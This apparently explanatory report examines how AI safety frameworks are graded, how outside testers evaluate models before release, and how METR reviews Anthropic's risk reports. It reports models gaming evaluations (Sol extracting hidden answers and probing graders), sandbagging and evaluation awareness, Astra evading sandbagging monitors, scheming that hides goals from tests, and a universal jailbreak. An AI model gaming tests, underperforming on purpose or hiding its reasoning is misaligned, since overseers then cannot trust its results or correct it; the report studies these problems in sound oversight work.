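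Two of Coggins and colleagues' other findings are weaker. They write that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous abilities, because OpenAI removed that level from the document. But removing the level only leaves OpenAI free to release such models, which in their own vocabulary means that the framework allows release rather than encourages it. Their comparison with the MIT catalogue mostly measures the framework's scope. The catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a plan for preventing mass-casualty events is not meant to cover, and they note that OpenAI tests for bias and several other problems outside the framework.

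A law can supply some of the force they found missing. California's Senate Bill 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A violation will be harder to show when a clause leaves the developer more discretion.

### From clauses to a percentage

In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company brings in third parties to test its models and how often it promises to test them. A framework scored 0% if it did not mention a practice and 100% if its treatment was exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Siméon Campos, who heads SaferAI, told Semafor that companies had taken a big step by writing plans at all,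 but that many were "still far from what experts consider to be adequate".

Stelling and colleagues, all of them SaferAI staff, later published the full method and results for twelve companies. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings:

- risk identification, which covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and the steps by which each could cause harm;
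- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit;
- risk treatment, or the safeguards and the checks on whether they keep working;
- risk governance, which includes who decides, who can object, and who audits.

One researcher scored the criteria under the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm wording scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

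Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total, so a reader can rebuild OpenAI's score:

| Heading | OpenAI's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 25% | 8.0 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 25% | 7.0 |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 25% | 9.5 |
| Risk governance | 35% | 25% | 8.75 |
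| Total | | | 33.25, rounded to 33% |

OpenAI's 32% for risk identification is itself a weighted average of three scores. It scored 62.5% on known risks (weight 40%), which is the average of 75% for covering them and 50% for explaining why it left some out. It scored 0% on searching for unknown risks (weight 20%) and 18% on modelling how a risk becomes a harm (weight 40%). The three parts contribute 25, 0 and about 7 points.

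OpenAI's 33% means that four readers, using a demanding standard from older industries, gave the wording of its framework about a third of the possible marks on average. It doesn't measure how much of the danger OpenAI has dealt with or how many of its promises it has kept. Better wording alone can raise the score. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, which the 2025 version lacks. If OpenAI restored that promise in enough detail to score 50% for it, its total would rise by 2.5 points and it would overtake Anthropic without running any new tests.

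The order at the top also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three headings shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be ahead by less than a point. There is no strong reason to prefer either set of weights, so the gap between the two companies means very little. Both would stay ahead of Cohere under any reasonable weights.

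The scores are more useful for showing what companies could promise but don't. A company that copied the best-scoring treatment of every criterion from the other eleven would reach 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing clauses would add up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can borrow board committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, so a lack of known methods is a poor excuse for leaving them out. In risk analysis, even the best clauses together would score only 39%. No company stated what probability of a disaster of a given size would make it stop. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report.

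### Letter grades from a panel

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

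| Company | Safety framework | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth", largely because of how they assign the power to stop a release. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its advisory group, that Google DeepMind lacks a clear decision-maker, and that Meta's board has no specified power over release decisions. xAI names no decision-making authority or oversight body, and the institute judged the company's thresholds to be effectively non-binding. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety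 frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework.

Readers can't recalculate these grades, as they can OpenAI's 33%, because the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential. It also isn't obvious what a D- measures. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework but received some credit for having safety teams and signing outside commitments. They were graded one step below xAI, which had published a framework.

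### Why graders disagree

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, whose scorecard covers many safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group measured. Meta published more explicit threat scenarios and firmer commitments to monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind hedged more of its text. Graders who also count research and model documentation judge Google DeepMind's safety effort to be stronger.

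When SaferAI's July 2025 rating placed Google DeepMind behind Meta, Google DeepMind told Time magazine, as Semafor reports, that the rating did not take all of its safety efforts into account. That is true. In its 2024 round, SaferAI had counted everything a company published, including research papers and system cards. It then deliberately narrowed the rating to the frameworks, on the grounds that a paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework states what it will keep doing. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in 2024, so at least part of its fall may have come from this change.

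Whether the reply answers the criticism depends on what the score is for. The unlisted work should count toward a score of how safe Google DeepMind's models are, but not toward one meant to hold the company to its word, because the company could stop that work tomorrow without breaking a promise. Anthropic has the same problem on a smaller scale. It described open-ended red-teaming for unknown dangers in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for that criterion because its framework contained no such commitment.

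A company can also do less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document similar to a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. They also found that companies outside the five leading developers earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether those companies have good ideas that the leaders should copy, or just find it easy to write ambitious promises about dangers that their weaker models are unlikely to pose.

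Even a sincere, detailed promise may be a bad one. A company earns marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for hiring an auditor even if the auditor lacks the necessary skill. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A reviewer would need test data and internal records to detect them.

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Although the institute's own panel did the grading, it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for the frameworks domain. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third in SaferAI's study, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The finding that deserves most confidence is that OpenAI's leadership has the final say over its advisory group. Coggins and colleagues, Stelling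 and colleagues, and the institute's reviewers all noticed this, and readers can check the wording themselves.

### Do grades change the text?

Graders hope a poor grade will embarrass a company into writing a better framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, but their evidence is weak. Judging by their titles, the works they cite are about recruitment and the shaming of corporate offenders, except for one about contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, which was evidently included by mistake. Stelling and colleagues document no case in which a company improved its framework because of a grade.

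Meta's rating from SaferAI rose between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, which may have been a response to the grading. But Meta published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit, and that promise explains the timing at least as well. xAI and Google DeepMind provide evidence against such an effect. They issued new versions of their frameworks in August and September 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were studying them and within about ten weeks of SaferAI's July rating, and both lost marks on several criteria. Google DeepMind's revision did make one improvement by extending its framework to harmful manipulation.

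The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies had published fuller frameworks by mid-2026, and notes that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching. Legal duties are a more likely cause of the fuller frameworks than the institute's grades, although the two are not entirely separate, since legislators can use a rubric to decide what to require.

OpenAI's unfinished rewrite may be a better test. The institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group and make its thresholds measurable. If the next version does either, it will be hard to tell whether the recommendations were the cause, because OpenAI announced the rewrite after the Hugging Face breach. A change log that named the criticism behind each revision would help, but Stelling and colleagues found no such explanation for the weakened clauses at xAI and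 Google DeepMind.

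## Testing a model against the plan's thresholds before release

Before release, outsiders can test whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. METR examines whether a model could drastically speed up AI research or keep itself running beyond human control. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio covers biology, and the security company Irregular covers cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, although one was a team from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

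### From the contract to the system card

The tester first signs a confidentiality agreement. Under the contract terms excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a tester may publish research on an unreleased model only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. OpenAI offers to pay every tester, in money or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts free access but no money.

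The company then supplies a version of the model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and outside tests often begin before the final one exists. METR published a dated log of its November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model:

- 4 November: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: It receives a version whose reasoning it can read, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model.
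- 7 November: It receives a newer checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI tells METR that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR had only about two days between hearing of the bug and sending its draft, though it describes this as a two-week evaluation. Except for some work on the early checkpoint, all its published results date from after it heard of the bug.

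Testers need different versions of a model for different questions. They want the safeguards off when they measure what a model can do, because a refusal reveals little about ability. OpenAI can supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version that users will get. OpenAI had switched off the filters around GPT-5.5 when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, but the model still refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from those tasks, according to OpenAI's system card. CAISI and AISI each received a version close to the one OpenAI would launch and another that refused less. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, where they might find a plan to do badly on purpose.

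The tests usually combine fixed questions, longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and free exploration by experts. SecureBio used all three on GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert score on the knowledge questions, and its results on the longer tasks were good but less conclusive. In conversation, it tended to identify dangerous requests and give only brief, general answers.

METR gave OpenAI a list of questions about things it could not test itself. In the November evaluation, OpenAI told METR, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, so its conclusion that the model posed little risk could be wrong if any of them were false, even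 if its own tests were sound.

After testing, the tester reports to the company, which usually publishes a summary in the system card. OpenAI lets testers check the facts in its summary but decides the final content, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind did not name the organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

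### How long testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the compiling, and the author asks readers to check the original documents. The table combines that list with answers that companies gave the Future of Life Institute, which are the source for Gemini and Grok.

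| Model | Tester | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not named | Over three weeks, at most five |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not named | Over five weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
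| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI told the institute that the longest continuous access it gave any GPT-5 tester was more than two weeks and at most three. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least twenty business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Only Grok 4's testing clearly meets that standard, and xAI reported the length of access itself without saying who did the testing.

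Many companies disclose that outsiders tested a model without saying for how long, so the record is too patchy to establish a trend in how much time testers get. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days where they used to get weeks. They also often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, so they can't run a large test even in the days they have.

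An outside tester may have too little time to assess a model before release. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment, according to miclchen, who cites Anthropic's system card. A company can also refuse access altogether. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report that Ticong (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

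Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester who publishes an unwelcome result might therefore worry about not being invited back, even if the contract protects its fee.

### What a result does to the company's claim

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the level for models that can attack well-defended systems unaided. It also reports the findings of three outside testers. Irregular found that the model solved 7 of its 11 long hacking challenges, up from 5 for the previous model. CAISI found it marginally more capable than an earlier OpenAI model. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed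 the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access.

None of these results contradicts OpenAI's classification, because a weakly defended network is much easier to attack than a hardened critical system. To overturn it, a tester would have to demonstrate something close to what the Critical definition describes. OpenAI itself ran the test closest to that definition, in which the model looked for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model found promising leads but produced no working attack of critical severity. The outside tests gave useful evidence about how dangerous the model was, but the main evidence for placing it below the Critical threshold came from OpenAI's own test.

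A tester can more easily show that a safeguard is weaker than the company believed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's refusals across many kinds of request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified, but AISI could not properly test that version.

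Red-teaming succeeded here in that an attack exposed a weakness and OpenAI changed the product before launch. But the people who found the weakness never got to confirm that OpenAI had fixed it. Shakeel Hashim concludes in Transformer that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. He grants that other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts, might stop an attacker who got past the refusals. His larger complaint is that OpenAI had no duty to listen to AISI. If a tester had concluded that GPT-5.5 was Critical, it would have reported this to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still have decided the classification.

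### One test, three answers

A numerical score can be hard to compare with a threshold, even though it looks simpler to use than an expert's judgment. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the same test produced three very different numbers.

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks and fitting a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. METR estimates a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, mostly by paying people to do the tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the model's success rate at 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

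Sol cheated on some of the tasks. In one it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the result depended on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
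|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 60 hours. Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two, so a company and its critic could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. One reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that steals the answer has not shown it can do the work. But breaking into the grading system is itself a skill, and the model might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

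Nobody can check a model against a numerical threshold until the company has set the counting rule, preferably before the test. The company would also have to say which part of the result it compares with the threshold. If the limit were 30 hours, for example, the best estimate under METR's standard rule would be well below it, but the upper end of the interval would be above it.

The rule had mattered much less seven months earlier, in the Codex-Max evaluation. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those as successes raised the horizon by 38%, from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. For Sol, the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest.

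OpenAI does not express its threshold for AI self-improvement in hours, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgment that draws on the company's data and only a little on the outside measurement.

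OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR writes that both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

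### What a clean result can rule out

Testers often report that a model never did the dangerous thing they were looking for. This is more reassuring the more times they tried, and a short calculation gives the limit on how much reassurance a given number of attempts can provide.

Suppose the model misbehaves with probability p each time, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, set that chance at 5% and solve:

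(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean runs, then, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n.

In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR put the model into three invented scenarios in which it could commit blackmail, leak information or let a person die. It ran each scenario ten times, and the model never took the harmful action. For a single scenario, the formula gives an upper limit of 3/10, or 30%, but it is a rough approximation for so few runs, and the exact limit is 26%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that would choose blackmail a quarter of the time. Pooling all thirty runs lowers the limit on the average rate across the three scenarios to about 10%. METR calls its sample very limited and draws no confident conclusion from it.

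Ruling out rarer failures takes far more runs. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to get the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a thousand. After 30,000, the limit is one in ten thousand, so a service handling a million similar requests a day could still fail a hundred times daily.

The tester must also notice any failures. METR used an AI monitor to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it catches the same share of real cases, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 3/(0.79n), or about 3.8/n. If the model underperforms on purpose but its reasoning shows no sign of it, the monitor catches nothing, and the tester can't learn from a clean record whether this happened.

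Even with perfect detection, the limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Testers choose their scenarios, so their runs are not a random sample of how people will use the model. If they choose harder cases than most users would create, the true rate in ordinary use is lower. But they may also miss a kind of request that reliably goes wrong, and malicious users will look for such requests and repeat whatever works. A million ordinary conversations with GPT-5.5 might never have included the jailbreak that AISI found in six hours, but anyone who knew it could have used it repeatedly. Running one scenario many times is also less informative than running the same number of different scenarios, because it mostly measures how consistently the model responds to that situation.

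### When the model knows it is a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. That assumption may fail if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. The model could behave better than usual during a test, or it could underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models' measured awareness of being tested went from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. He also describes models that search for the file that contains the grading program and reason about what the grader wants. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This is much stronger evidence of a problem than the awareness figures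 alone, since it indicates that some models behave well partly because they think they are being tested.

METR found Sol's misconduct reassuring in one respect. Sol cheated and hid some of its misbehaviour, but clumsily enough for OpenAI and METR to notice. METR reasons that the same monitoring would probably also have revealed something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. By the same reasoning, a future model that misbehaved much less would be harder to interpret, because it might be more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR writes that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

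Models may already be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than the earlier Sol, which gives monitors less to work with. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model could also underperform on purpose under adversarial testing in ways that escaped monitors built to catch this. The result shows that Astra can do this when testers push it to, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold.

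### Testing before the model is finished

A model can cause harm before its final version exists. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote on X, according to Axios. He argued that an intelligent model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test. Apollo Research later wrote that testing the final version could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

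METR has tried to deal with this by forecasting. In the Codex-Max evaluation, it extended the trend in time horizons and estimated that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, even on pessimistic assumptions. METR judged such horizons too short for the catastrophes that worried it, so its finding also covered models OpenAI had not yet built. But the forecast assumed no sudden breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power, and an outsider has little way of knowing whether either is coming.

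Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) starts from the idea that a scheming model escapes detection only if it picks its moments well and people cannot follow its reasoning. A finished model might meet both conditions. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal the harmful goal openly, before further training taught the model to hide it. Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, which require increasingly sensitive access in some cases:

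- tests of intermediate checkpoints, run either by the outsider or by the company on the outsider's behalf;
- inspection of the training data and of the tasks and rewards used in training;
- review of the decisions the company made when something went wrong during training.

The last of these addresses what can happen when a company sees alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples with nicer reasoning. If the company does this often enough, the model may learn to stop writing such statements without changing its behaviour. Each correction could be sensible by itself, and someone who saw only the final model would not know how many the company had made.

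Apollo admits it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody knows exactly how to test for the stable, ambitious scheming it worries about, because nobody has yet seen it emerge outside experiments. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to gain if they become standard. But the argument for testing earlier does not depend entirely on scheming, because a model that can break into other companies' systems during a test is already dangerous, whether or not it has a hidden goal.

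The companies take a more cautious view of what outsiders should do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, holds that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders three roles: checking the company's own tests and reasoning, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do the work well. It also warns that even expert attackers may miss a method that someone discovers after release.

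The Forum is right that outsiders could not take over testing before release. METR needed OpenAI's answers and test scores to reach its conclusions, and OpenAI's staff could test GPT-5.5 for longer and with more computing power than any outside tester. But the Forum also lets the developer decide when outsiders assess a model and in how much depth. Its argument about expertise does not justify this, because a company that knows its model better than anyone else can still have a reason to bring in outside testers late.

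Apollo argues that earlier assessment need not slow companies down. Testing a final version delays its release, whereas outsiders could examine a training run while it continues. The main obstacle is secrecy, because training methods are among a company's most valuable information and outsiders cannot forget what they learn. Apollo suggests beginning with old training runs, whose secrets are less useful to competitors, or with the short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

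## Reviewing risk reports and safeguards from inside the company

Many promises in a safety framework are about what the company does, and nobody can check those by prompting its model. If a company promises to monitor the AI agents its staff use, a reviewer needs to know how many agents are running and which ones are monitored, and only the company has those records. OpenAI requires some safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment", but the public cannot see how many employees use an unreleased model or what it can access on the company's computers. After an incident, the alerts that staff received and their messages about them also stay inside the company.

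Anyone who tests only the finished model also cannot see how it was trained. Anthropic disclosed several lapses in training and monitoring in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these include exposing models' reasoning to grading and an instance in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Tests of a released model would be very unlikely to reveal either.

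### How METR challenges a risk report

Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later add to its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

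A small team at METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August and began reviewing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) breaks Anthropic's argument into separate claims. Anthropic had described nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that each contributed little risk. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. For each claim, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It rated its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection adds real doubt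 about a claim, and a critical one would probably overturn Anthropic's main conclusion.

METR then asked for the evidence behind the claims. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. It also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not passed the fourth-level autonomy threshold, a decision the public had been able to read about but not examine.

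Where METR could not check a fact itself, it asked for a written assurance, using a checklist like one it had introduced with OpenAI for GPT-5, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, among other things, that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and that METR had enough access to get results comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

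METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, because an employee who knows about a problem can contradict a specific answer more easily than a general statement that the model is safe. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees in private. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because a misstatement by the company would go unnoticed only if the interviewed employees independently made the same one.

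The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the issue in a public system card. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, so a written assurance can be wrong even when a company doesn't intend to mislead.

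An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic changed the report or supplied more information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. But it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for improvements in method, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap. METR also relied on Anthropic's statement that it had received no internal reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

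METR read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and found the removals justified. It considered whether they were narrow, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR's review gives readers some information about passages they can't evaluate themselves. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

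### Agreement about the risk, doubts about the evidence

Anthropic turned the pilot into a regular practice in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy committed it to risk reports and external review of them. METR reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had completed on 11 February. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR the five passages it had redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives these verdicts on the four main claims:

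| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
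| The model's limits make ambitious harmful action very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

The uncertain verdict weakens the claim above it in the table, because a model able to hide dangerous goals could have passed the tests anyway. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR did not expect the survey to reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Even so, it agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) admits that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

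METR dropped or downgraded some objections after reading Anthropic's explanations in private correspondence. The public risk report does not include those explanations, so readers have to trust METR as well as Anthropic on these points. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out a hidden task. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

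METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's February reporting, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned revisions, but METR still considered the evidence inadequate in the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

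Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, five weeks before METR published the first of these reviews and three months before it published the second. Weeks of harmless public use are evidence about a model, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model. METR's verdict on Anthropic's argument therefore matters more for that decision than its agreement with the conclusion, and its verdict on the automated research argument was negative. This did not affect the release. METR assessed whether Anthropic's claims were true, not whether the company had followed its policy, and a company can keep a promise to have its reports reviewed even if the reviewer finds them unconvincing.

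The reviews have continued. METR's *Updates* page lists two on sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November.

### Four companies in one assessment

A review of a risk report starts from the company's own argument, so the company has chosen which dangers to discuss. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes plans for a different kind of assessment, in which METR would build the case itself and examine each company as a whole instead of a single model. This suits risks from internal use, because a company's staff may work with a powerful model for months before its release, or with one that is never released.

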